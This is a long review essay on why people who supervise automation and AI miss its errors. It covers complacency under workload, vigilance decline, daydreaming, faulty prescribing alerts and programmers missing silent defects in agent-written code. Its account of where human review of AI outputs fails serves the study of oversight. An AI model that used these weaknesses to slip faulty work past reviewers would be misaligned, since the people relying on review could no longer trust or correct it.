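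Accident investigations are especially open to this objection. Prinzel cites the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit, which killed 154 people, as an example of complacency. The crew took off without extending the wing flaps and slats, and the system that should have warned them did not work. Investigators blamed the crew for not using the taxi checklist. Skipping a checklist is surely bad practice on any flight. But nobody would have investigated this one if the flaps had happened to be set correctly, so a list of crashes can't show how often crews skip checks or how often skipping them does harm.

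Whether a check is worth making depends on its cost and on what it can be expected to save:

check if p × h × L > C

Here p is the chance that the output is faulty, h is the chance that a check catches the fault, L is the loss if the fault gets through, and C is the effort the check takes.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's outputs are faulty, a check catches 80% of faults, and a missed fault takes 100 minutes to repair later. A check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes of repair time. Checking takes three minutes for a reviewer with nothing else to do, but six for a busy one, who also has to put down another job and find their place in it again. The totals for 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty, are as follows.

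| Reviewer | Faults missed | Minutes spent checking | Minutes spent repairing missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, checks everything | 10 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Free, checks nothing | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Busy, checks everything | 10 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Busy, checks nothing | 50 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Only the reviewer with time to spare should check, so the busy one misses five times as many faults despite being no less able or careful. Once one of those 50 faults causes trouble, the decision not to check will seem negligent, even though it was right on average.

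This is a good objection, but it holds only if the reviewer bears the consequences of missed faults. If each missed fault also takes up 900 minutes of customers' time, a check saves 40 minutes on average, and even the busy reviewer ought to make it. A reviewer who counts only their own time would still skip it. Much of the AI work that people review is done for somebody else, so a choice that is sensible for the reviewer may be bad for the people affected as a whole.

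The reviewer also has to know the failure rate. On these numbers, checking is worthwhile for the free reviewer when more than 3.75% of outputs are faulty, and for the busy one when more than 7.5% are. People don't learn such rates very accurately. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which 260 students classified ships with an automated adviser's help and estimated its reliability after each decision. When reliability changed, their estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind and never fully caught up. The adviser's most recent performance strongly influenced the estimates.

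The delta rule, one of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues compared, shows how a run of good outputs could mislead a reviewer. Under this rule, a person moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. Suppose the fraction is one tenth and a reviewer correctly believes that 5% of outputs are faulty. After 20 good outputs in a row, their estimate falls to 5% × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.6%, even though the failure rate has not changed. The chance that 20 outputs are all good is 36% (0.95²⁰). The reviewer then stops checking because they no longer think it is worth three minutes.

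The students in those experiments found out each time whether the adviser had been right. A reviewer who stops checking finds out only if a fault causes visible trouble, so the mistaken estimate may last a long time. The reviewer ends up checking too little, even though each step is reasonable given what they have seen.

It is harder to tell how well the objection fits the 1993 results. Participants had been told to concentrate on the other tasks, so they were partly following instructions when they gave the gauges little attention. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an optimal way to divide attention in this kind of simulation and compared it with earlier data. The optimum was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less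 efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

That counts against the idea that people had slowly grown careless, but it doesn't show that they were monitoring well. The people with alternating automation caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on their other tasks, which suggests that extra checks took little away from those tasks and were worth making. Participants with constant automation probably checked too little, for some reason other than gradually increasing overconfidence.

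Some later researchers avoid the hindsight problem by measuring the checking itself. Bahner and colleagues worked out in advance which readings a person needed to verify the aid's diagnosis, then counted how many of them people looked up, whether or not the diagnosis was wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, used eye tracking to assess whether people verified an AI's suggestions in a time-critical monitoring task, because a correct decision does not prove that the person checked.

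A skipped check lets the fault through even if skipping it was sensible, so busy reviewers still catch fewer faults. But the objection does affect what might help. People who skip checks because they take too much effort won't respond much to a reminder to be careful, but they might respond to easier checks or higher stakes. Chang and colleagues raised the stakes in the spreadsheet study by increasing the penalty for errors.

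### Newer evidence on reliance under load

The finding that people catch fewer automation failures when they have more to do has held up well outside the original simulation, though the finding about reliability has held up less well. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, under both high and low workload. They detected fewer failures under high workload. But they detected failures about equally well at all three levels of reliability, and eye tracking showed that they spread their attention fairly evenly over the displays.

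Load reduced detection, but people did not look at the 95% display least. On the complacency view, one would expect busy people to save time by neglecting the machines they had most reason to trust. They may not have learned which display was which, or may have found it easier to scan all three in turn than to keep track. Lost capacity could explain the result just as well as complacency.

The same participants failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Misses are harder to notice because, unlike false alarms, they look exactly like normal operation. Similarly, people who use an automatic checker for agent actions see when it wrongly blocks a harmless command, but have no particular reason to look at a dangerous one that it lets through.

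There is less evidence from people working with current AI, and much of it concerns effort rather than a second task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably. That fits the effort side of the formula and the role of trust in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. But some people may have noticed an error and not bothered to fix it, so the experiment doesn't measure checking alone, and nobody in it had a second task. Studies that added interruptions directly have had mixed results, and in some simulated prescribing studies the interruptions made no difference.

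Designers of AI tools have begun to treat complacency as a side effect of reducing busy people's workload. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes software that handles more security alerts on its own when the person on watch is overloaded. This should spare tired operators a stream of false alarms, which people also learn to ignore. But the paper warns that operators could learn to approve the remaining alerts without thinking, and that complacency gets worse under the same load that triggers the extra automation. The software must therefore keep sending some cases back for human review. The proposal relies on the older experiments and has no new data on whether operators would check those cases.

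## The case that a second stimulus can keep a monitor alert

People don't necessarily watch well just because they have no other work. In Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment, people who had only a simple watching task were worse at catching a failure near the end of half an hour than near the start. Psychologists began studying this decline during the Second World War, when Britain's air force asked Norman Mackworth why radar operators were missing German submarines. As Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report the rare double steps. Over a two-hour watch, detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

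One explanation is underload, a level of demand so low that attention drifts from the task. If this is right, hardly anybody watching a quiet screen is still paying full attention after half an hour, so a monitor with a light second task should be compared with one who is daydreaming. A small second task may well take less attention than a daydream does. This is compatible with the capacity view, because extra demand could harm people who are fully occupied and still help people who are nearly idle. The 2026 voice-deepfake experiment seemed to show that even a stimulus requiring no response could help.

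### Daydreaming supervisors

People who supervise automation often daydream. For *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) had 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory supervise an autopilot that steered a simulated drone around obstacles. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a question on a second screen about what they had just been thinking. Thoughts unrelated to the task made up 30% of the answers in the first ten minutes of a 50-minute session and 47% in the last ten.

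Each volunteer supervised two autopilots in separate sessions, one that chose the wrong side in 7% of cases and one that did so in 40%. They trusted the better one more, but their minds did not wander significantly more often while they supervised it. Mind wandering therefore seems partly separate from complacency, which grows with trust, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

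Professional pilots' minds also wander. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment in which Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler questioned pilots during simulated approaches to landing. When the automation did more and the pilots had no need to interact with it, they tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

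It is harder to show that daydreaming causes misses. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute online task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3. Between the first and last thirds of the task, an index of accuracy fell by about 7% and ratings of mind-wandering rose by 26%. Students whose mind-wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (a correlation of −0.48). But tiredness could have caused both changes, or students who noticed they were doing badly could have stopped trying. To test whether daydreaming causes misses, researchers have to reduce it and see whether accuracy recovers.

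### Four ways an added demand could help

The oldest idea concerns arousal, meaning wakefulness and readiness to react. If people perform worst when they are drowsy or agitated and best somewhere in between, a graph of performance against arousal is an upside-down U. In an invented example, a monitor's detection rate in per cent is 90 − 4(a − 5)², where a is arousal on a scale from 0 to 10. Background music that adds 2 to arousal raises a drowsy monitor's detection rate (a = 2) from 54% to 86%, but lowers an alert monitor's (a = 5) from 90% to 74%. On this view, anything stimulating should help a drowsy monitor, whether or not it calls for a response.

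The evidence for the curve is weak. Writers usually trace it to a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, in which mice received electric shocks for entering the wrong box. The mice learned fastest with medium shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but stronger shocks worked better when the boxes were easy to tell apart. Nobody measured the mice's arousal, and learning to avoid a shock has little in common with watching a log. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a more relevant recent study in which people's vigilance declined markedly under low and high cognitive load but not under intermediate load. Researchers have not always replicated that result. The theory is also very hard to refute when nobody measures arousal separately, because a researcher can explain any result by assuming that people started on one side of the peak or the other.

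Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed a different mechanism in *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2002). Kahneman had suggested that the supply of attention grows when work becomes more demanding. Young and Stanton argued that it also shrinks when work becomes too easy, so an idle monitor has less attention available when something goes wrong. They tested this in a driving simulator with different amounts of automation. In spare moments, drivers compared rotated figures in a corner of the screen. Drivers with more automation gave fewer correct answers per second spent looking at the figures.

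That is consistent with shrinking capacity, but a driver with nothing else to do also has no reason to hurry. If the theory is right, a steady, moderate demand should keep a monitor's capacity from shrinking, while music the person can ignore should do much less. Under the arousal theory, the music should help.

Third, the second task may displace mind-wandering. In the resource-control theory of David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek (2015), the total amount of attention stays constant, but the mind wanders by default, and people need executive control, the ability to direct their own thinking, to keep it on a task. As the session goes on, this control weakens and more attention goes to unrelated thoughts. A light second task could use some of the attention that would otherwise go to daydreaming.

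Suppose a monitor catches 50% of faults while daydreaming and 90% while focused, and a second task reduces daydreaming but lowers the focused rate to 85%. The timing of the second task would then matter, because it could help when the monitor would otherwise daydream but would cause more missed faults when the monitor would have stayed focused anyway.

| Point in session | Second task | Share of time daydreaming | Faults caught while focused | Faults caught overall |
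|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | No | 10% | 90% | 86% |
| Early | Yes | 5% | 85% | 83% |
| Late | No | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Late | Yes | 20% | 85% | 78% |

The same second task lowers performance by three points early on, when there is little daydreaming to displace, and raises it by eight points later. The task also has to be light, because the late benefit would disappear if it lowered the focused rate to 75%.

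Researchers disagree about why control weakens. Hemmerich and colleagues write that, under the theory, people drift into less effortful ways of working because a target is so unlikely to appear. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement*, describe the theory as one in which exerting control uses it up. If Gartenberg and colleagues are right, a second task might displace some daydreams but would also use up control faster.

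The last mechanism, the accessory stimulus effect, is the best established and probably the least useful to a monitor. People usually respond to a visual signal some tens of milliseconds faster when an irrelevant sound accompanies it. Hackley and Valle-Inclán (1998) recorded the brain activity that appears when one hand prepares to move. The sound shortened the time before this activity began but not the time from then to the key press, so it seems to speed up some process that comes before the movement.

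This effect concerns reaction time, and the people in such experiments would nearly always have noticed the signal without the sound. A faster response isn't necessarily better, since Michael Posner and colleagues found in 1973 that a warning signal could make people both quicker and more likely to make mistakes. The sound must also come at almost the same moment as the signal, which nobody can arrange for a fault that hasn't been found yet. Music or a video playing throughout the session isn't timed to the faults at all.

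### The case that watching is already tiring

Overload theorists argue that a monitor has no attention to spare, because watching for rare events takes continuous effort that drains mental resources faster than people can restore them. Although the tasks look trivial, people report that they are hard work. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which the decline was steeper on more demanding tasks, and in which lack of sleep made it worse. If a shortage of resources causes the decline, a second task should speed it up and rest should remedy it.

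These findings suggest that boredom isn't the only reason monitors miss things. But the reports of hard work don't settle the question, because keeping one's mind on something boring takes effort. The opportunity-cost theory of Robert Kurzban and colleagues explains this effort without assuming that a mental resource runs out. It holds that people constantly compare the value of continuing a task with the value of whatever else they could do with the same attention, often without being aware of it. When the task is dull, the alternatives soon seem more valuable. A bigger reward or a more interesting task should then restore performance at once, which would be surprising if the person had run out of resources. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, rewards do improve vigilance, but only for a short time.

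### Talking at the wheel

Drivers on long, empty roads often phone somebody to stay awake. Atchley, Chan and Gregersen tested a simplified version of such a call in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*. Students drove on a straight, almost empty simulated highway for 90 minutes, divided into nine blocks of about ten minutes. For the second task, drivers heard a recorded word every four seconds and replied with the first word that came to mind.

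One group did this only in the last block. Another did it throughout the first block and for two minutes in each later one. A third group listened to episodes of a radio show, and a fourth had no second task. The researchers measured how much each car wandered in its lane (the standard deviation of its position) and afterwards asked drivers which billboards they remembered.

| Second task | Lane wander in last block | Billboards recalled |
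|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 m | 64% |
| Radio show | 0.46 m | 49% |
| Words throughout the drive | 0.49 m | 34% |
| Words in last block only | 0.38 m | 64% |

When the late group began talking, their lane wander fell from 0.51 to 0.38 metres, and their brain activity shifted towards a pattern associated with alertness. No other group changed significantly at that point. The radio show may have helped a little, since its listeners steered more steadily than people with no second task, but their brain recordings showed no sign of greater alertness. An earlier experiment by Atchley and Chan, using a drive of about 25 minutes, also found a benefit from talking late but not from talking throughout.

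This is the clearest experimental case for a well-timed second task, and it fits the daydreaming explanation fairly well, but the study is small. Each group had ten drivers, and the researchers excluded 29 of the original 69 participants because of equipment failures and movement that spoiled the recordings. The late group's good memory for billboards is weak evidence that talking does no harm, because they had passed most of the billboards before they started talking. Drivers who talked throughout remembered only about half as many.

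A steadier car may not mean a more attentive driver. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) reports that on a windless, predictable drive, people kept their lane better when a second task drew their attention away from driving. It suggests that skilled steering runs on automatic routines, and that drivers with less attention to spare may interfere with them less. Atchley and colleagues accept that something like this could explain why people who talked at the start of the drive also steered steadily. They argue that the improvement late in the drive is different because the brain recordings changed as well. Sudden stop signs, which presumably wake drivers up, also reduced small steering corrections as talking did. That makes greater alertness plausible. But Atchley and colleagues don't compare how quickly or reliably the groups reacted to the stop signs, so their paper can't show that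 talking helped anybody notice a hazard.

A second experiment casts doubt on the importance of timing. In *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task When Feeling Fatigued*, Chan and Atchley had 12 people complete the 90-minute drive three times: without a second task, with one at the end, and with one in every block. This time the task was to listen to 20-second stories and retell them. Lane wander fell from 0.49 to 0.41 metres when the late task began. In the last block, it was 0.46 metres with no second task and 0.42 metres with the task throughout, which was not significantly different from the late condition. However, drivers followed the car in front more closely when they had the task throughout (109 feet, compared with 123 in the late condition), so the steadier steering may have come with a smaller margin of safety.

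The driving results look less promising for monitors when people play the same word game during a detection task. Chan (2008) tried this in a master's thesis, *Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task*. In one experiment, 120 students watched digits for about 21 minutes and pressed a key for every digit except 3. Wrong presses for the 3 increased significantly over time in the other groups but not among people who started the word game near the end, though the difference between the groups' trends was not itself significant. The late starters also failed to respond to 25 of 200 ordinary digits, up from 6, which suggests that they sometimes stopped doing the task altogether, and pressing the key less often would also reduce their wrong presses.

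In the other experiment, 60 students watched for half an hour for a shape like the letter I among shapes like an H. They missed so few that a second task could hardly have improved detection. Students who started the word game late still slowed by about 70 milliseconds over the session, about as much as those with no second task.

### Doodles, short breaks and music

The best-known result in favour of a second task is from Andrade's *What Does Doodling do?* (2009). Forty people listened to a deliberately dull telephone message of about two and a half minutes and wrote down the names of people coming to a party. Half also shaded in printed shapes while they listened. The doodlers wrote down an average of 7.8 of the eight names, compared with 7.1 for the others, and remembered 29% more in a surprise test.

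This result is more relevant to monitoring than most of the others because it shows a gain in detection. But eight names in less than three minutes are not rare events, and both groups caught nearly all of them. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports Andrade's theory that doodling takes up just enough mental resources to stop people daydreaming. The experiment did not test this theory directly, and Andrade said that more research was needed.

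Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras (2011) claimed that an even smaller interruption could remove the vigilance decrement. They had 84 people watch lines on a screen and report the occasional short one. One group had memorised some digits beforehand, and twice during the session they had to respond when one of those digits appeared. Their detection did not decline, while everyone else's did, even among people who saw the digits but had been told to ignore them. Ariga and Lleras argued that people lose focus on a goal that never changes, much as they stop noticing the feel of their clothes, and that briefly switching to another goal restores that focus.

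The result has not held up. William Helton and Paul Russell tried similar interruptions in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (2012) and did not find the benefit. In a later experiment, *Rest is best* (2015), they interrupted a watching task with either complete rest or another task, and people performed best after the rest. Overload theorists would expect this. If Ariga and Lleras were right, another task should have worked too, since it also replaces the original goal for a while.

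Background music fits the hopeful view better, because it requires no response. Luca Kiss and Karina Linnell (2021) had 40 students do a simple reaction-time task in silence and with music they had chosen themselves. With music, the students reported being focused on the task more often and daydreaming less. They also responded faster when focused than when daydreaming. Even so, the music made no significant difference to their overall speed or consistency. The extra focus may have been too small to affect their speed noticeably, or the music may have slowed them about as much as the daydreaming would have.

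### Four hours with unmanned vehicles

Mary Cummings and colleagues (2013) studied a task closer to the daily work of supervising software. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, people spent four hours overseeing a simulated team of largely automated vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the second best, who scored only 1% lower, was distracted for nearly a third of it and switched back to the vehicles at regular intervals. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

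The top performers were distracted for a little over a third of the session, compared with almost half for the average participant, so their results do not show that distraction helped. The researchers also did not assign people to be distracted, so the top performers may simply have been better at the job. The results do suggest that people can do other things during a long, quiet watch and still perform well, provided they return to it often enough. An operator who needs to act every 20 minutes can look away for far longer than one who has ten seconds to spot a shifted pointer.

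### Faster, more focused or more accurate

Faster responses, better reported focus and steadier steering do not show that people detect more, although they are often cited as if they did. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance during a supervisory task*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people check a simulated autopilot's decisions for 90 minutes, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between decisions. People responded more slowly after long gaps. This is good evidence that idle supervisors disengage, but a supervisor can respond more slowly and still notice every bad decision.

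Slow responses become misses when time is limited, as do the delays that a second task causes. Gartenberg and colleagues had 57 students watch pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes and press a key for certain combinations. One version required them to compare the letters with a rule held in memory, while the other required them to compare the letters only with each other. Detection declined more steeply in the memory version only when the researchers counted slow responses as errors. Eye tracking showed that delays grew during the session, especially in the later steps of each judgement. A stimulus that made monitors faster might therefore improve detection only when their time is limited.

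Whether a second stimulus helps also depends on why monitors miss events. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one study, which fitted detailed response curves, found that people became more reluctant to respond, less sensitive and more prone to lapses as they watched. Two later studies using the same approach confirmed only the reluctance and the lapses. A second stimulus could plausibly prevent some lapses by keeping people awake or interrupting daydreams. It is less obvious why music or a word game would make a monitor more willing to flag a doubtful item.

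Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a unified explanation, and that resource-control theory has some early support but has been little tested. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) looked for patterns predicted by several theories at once. In two experiments, 123 people pressed a pedal for every letter except X while using a steering wheel to follow a moving target. Overload should cause performance to decline when the letters come quickly, and underload when they come slowly. If people are shifting their attention to whichever task seems more worthwhile, performance should improve on one task as it declines on the other.

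The first experiment had mixed results. While doing both tasks, people kept responding to about 98% of the letters, but more and more slowly. Their ability to hold back for an X improved and then worsened when the gaps between letters were one or four seconds, and stayed level when the gaps were two seconds. This looks a little like the inverted U, though three gap lengths are too few to establish a curve. Rann and Almor favour an explanation that combines overload, underload and opportunity cost. Their experiment can't show whether steering helped or harmed detection, because everyone did the letter task alone first and both tasks second, and any difference could also come from practice or fatigue.

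When a second task has helped, it has usually come late in a long session. Andrade's doodling study is a partial exception because the message was short, but its participants had just finished another experiment and were probably already bored. The main task has also been dull, such as watching an empty road or listening to a rambling phone call. The second task has been light and has mostly used a different channel, with drivers speaking while they watched the road and doodlers shading while they listened. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which a working-memory load made vigilance decline faster only when it used the same sense as the watching task, although another study found no such effect even when both tasks used the same sense.

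The second task may also work better when it is unrelated to the first. In *Boring and Demanding*, a paper on people monitoring partly automated cars, a task unrelated to driving slowed the vigilance decrement, but a driving-related one did not. The digit counting in the deepfake experiment by Josephs and colleagues was also unrelated to the main task, but the fakes were common and the digits appeared on the videos. So even someone who believes in underload should expect a loss of accuracy there.

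## The case that missed AI errors come mainly from other causes

A reviewer with nothing else to do can still approve faulty work. They may not know enough to recognise the fault, they may trust the system too much to look for one, or they may think the job is too unimportant for a long check.

If these are the main causes, undistracted people should miss many errors, and interrupting them should make little difference. Several experiments confirm that undistracted people miss many errors. An experiment with medical students also tested interruptions and found no effect.

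### Prescribing with faulty alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient, which the student had to spot and leave out.

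For three patients, the software correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For another three, it gave no alert about that drug and a false alert about a safe one. For the remaining three, it gave no alerts. Students could look up any drug in a built-in reference. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, so they should always double-check.

Prescribing the dangerous drug counted as an omission error, and leaving out the safe drug counted as a commission error.

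| Alerts | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Faulty | 78% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most omission errors. Faulty alerts added 29 percentage points to omission errors and 57 to commission errors, which is strong evidence of automation bias. But students missed the dangerous drug about half the time even with no alerts and no time limit. Over-reliance on the software therefore explains only about three in eight of the omission errors with faulty alerts. The students would probably have made the rest anyway, because they didn't know the drug was dangerous and either didn't look it up or didn't understand what they read.

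The interruption came once per scenario, for one patient in each alert condition, while the student was reading the drug reference. To continue, the student had to find three pieces of information and remember them while calculating a dose. When alerts were faulty, the omission rate was 79% with or without the interruption. Giving students eight drugs to prescribe instead of three made no significant difference either.

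This is the most direct evidence that distraction matters little, but it is a weak test. Students could resume in their own time, with the half-finished order still on the screen. The interruption also came after they had opened the reference, so the experiment didn't test whether interruptions stop people from opening it. Lyell and colleagues planned the sample to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more between faulty alerts and no alerts. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug 55% of the time when interrupted and 46% of the time in the same kind of scenario without an interruption. That difference could be due to chance, but it is larger than the loss from counting digits in the deepfake experiment by Josephs and colleagues.

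Researchers had generally believed that automation bias appeared only when people did several tasks at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence and found the bias in single tasks too, mostly in diagnosis, where checking the machine's answer is complicated. They concluded that the bias is associated with cognitive load but not only with multitasking. Few of the studies they reviewed reported a significance test against a control condition, so the pattern is tentative.

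If this holds, it matters for code review, which is more like diagnosis than watching a gauge. In the flight-simulator experiments, people who only had to watch the gauges caught most failures. A programmer who only has to review an agent's changes may do much worse, because checking whether code is correct takes far more than a glance.

### Why people who miss errors report less load

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, recount that in their 2018 analysis of the same experiment, students who made omission errors reported significantly lower load than those who didn't. If overload had caused these errors, the students who made them should have reported higher load. For commission errors, there was no difference in reported load.

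Low load may be a result of not checking. Comparing a page of drug information with a patient's history takes effort, so a student who skips the comparison will find the task easier and miss more errors. A link between low load and missed errors therefore doesn't show that load is harmless or helpful.

The computer logs from the experiment support this explanation. Significantly fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous drug when they had faulty alerts than when they had none. Among students who opened any reference, those without alerts spent about 34% of their time reading references, compared with 27% for those with faulty alerts and 18% for those with correct ones. The researchers assigned the alerts, so the alerts very probably caused the drop in checking. It is less certain that checking helped students catch errors, because careful or knowledgeable students may both check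 more and recognise more errors.

The results for the longer lists also suggest that load did not cause the errors directly. Students rated these lists as more demanding, but when the alerts were faulty, students made omission errors on 75% of the longer lists and 79% of the shorter ones, which is not a significant difference.

Ratings of load can therefore hide the effect of a distraction. In an invented example, reviewers rate their load at 3 out of 10 when they don't check an output, checking adds 3 points, and a second task adds 1. Undistracted reviewers check 80% of outputs, so their average rating is 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4. Distracted reviewers check only 40%, so their average is 3 + 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.2. If a check catches a fault 80% of the time, undistracted reviewers catch 64% of faults and distracted reviewers catch 32%. The second task halves the catch rate, yet the distracted reviewers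 report slightly less load.

Skipped checks explain only some of the missed errors. With faulty alerts, 46% of students made an omission error despite opening the reference that could have prevented it, and without alerts, 35% did. Students who missed errors spent only slightly less of their time on references than those who caught them (25% against 28%). Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that people who rely on a machine may look at the right information without really processing it. That can't explain the misses without alerts, when students had no machine to rely on. In those cases, some students probably read the reference but didn't see how it applied to the patient.

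### Defects that passed the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* shows in more detail how undistracted people miss errors in AI-written code. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers use a coding agent to write six short Python functions each, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that failed the software's checks, and one had a silent defect that passed them. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

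In one task, the agent had to add up what club members owed, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not have revealed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have been zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The researchers traced how each attempt ended.

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
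|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a different, plausible problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures came from people who did nothing beyond the required checks. Most of the others checked the code in a way that could not have revealed the defect. A reviewer can look at every output and still never test the part that is wrong, which complicates the idea that busy people miss faults because they don't look. For the same reason, a count of how often people check will overstate how well they review.

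Participants rarely realised they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness nearly a point higher, on average, for the task in which they succeeded.

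A person who is wrongly confident has no reason to keep looking, even with plenty of time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't show that more time would have prevented the failures, because finding a defect adds the work of fixing it and testing the fix. Extra time also doesn't help much if somebody spends it on the wrong test. In a task about merging class times, the agent wrongly joined classes that ran back to back. Participants spent longer on it than on the refund task (8.7 minutes against 6.1), but only one of 12 fixed the defect, compared with nine of 12 for the refunds.

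Skill seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The less experienced programmers were about as confident as the others, so they could not compensate by asking for help when they most needed it.

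Motivation probably also played a part. One participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, which may be a sensible way to ration checks, as Moray and Inagaki argued for people who monitor machines. After the researchers showed participants how their first-round solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, but their checks were better aimed. One began to suspect a trap after learning that a solution had failed. Practice may explain some of the gain, but many people evidently could have caught more in the first round without a lighter workload.

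Visible failures may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed the checks, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. That comparison is fragile because only six people contributed to the second figure. If a failure only made people more alert for a while, detection should then have fallen back to its usual level, which was about 39% before any visible failure. The drop to 9% suggests that chance exaggerated the difference, even though it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

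Because the study had no second task, it can't show how many more defects people would miss while answering messages.

### Following a wrong answer

Similar failures occur when people judge text. For *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 of a language model's answers to reasoning questions. In seven of them, the researchers changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch.

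Participants recognised an estimated 25% of the faulty answers when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. They also wrongly rejected between 19% and 29% of the sound answers. The rate was 29% for short answers, so participants did no better than guessing on those. There were so few faulty answers at each length that quirks of particular questions could easily explain why participants did best on medium-length ones. The poor detection overall is harder to dismiss, and it occurred without a second task to divide participants' attention.

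Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Most participants could consult an AI assistant if they wanted. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

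In the first study, which had 359 participants, people without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Having the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though it was wrong about half the time.

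These results are good evidence that wrong advice misleads people who are free to think for themselves, but weaker evidence of surrender. The researchers recorded whether people adopted an answer, not how hard they thought about it, so someone who read the assistant's explanation carefully and was convinced would count as surrendering. The wrong answers were also the ones people tend to give on their own. Participants got 54% of the puzzles wrong without the assistant and 68% wrong when a wrong assistant was available, so much of the apparent surrender may be agreement with a mistake they would have made anyway.

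The second study is the time-pressure study that PsyPost reported. The 30-second limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% on the one puzzle that everyone had to do without the assistant. The table gives the results for people who used the assistant at least twice.

| Assistant's answer | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 71% |
| Wrong | 20% | 12% |

These people did eight or nine percentage points worse with the time limit. They did about 60 points worse with wrong advice than with right advice, whether or not there was a limit, so the quality of the advice mattered far more. But we can't tell from these comparisons which cause is larger in ordinary work, because the difference between the two effects would have been smaller with a stricter limit or less tempting wrong answers.

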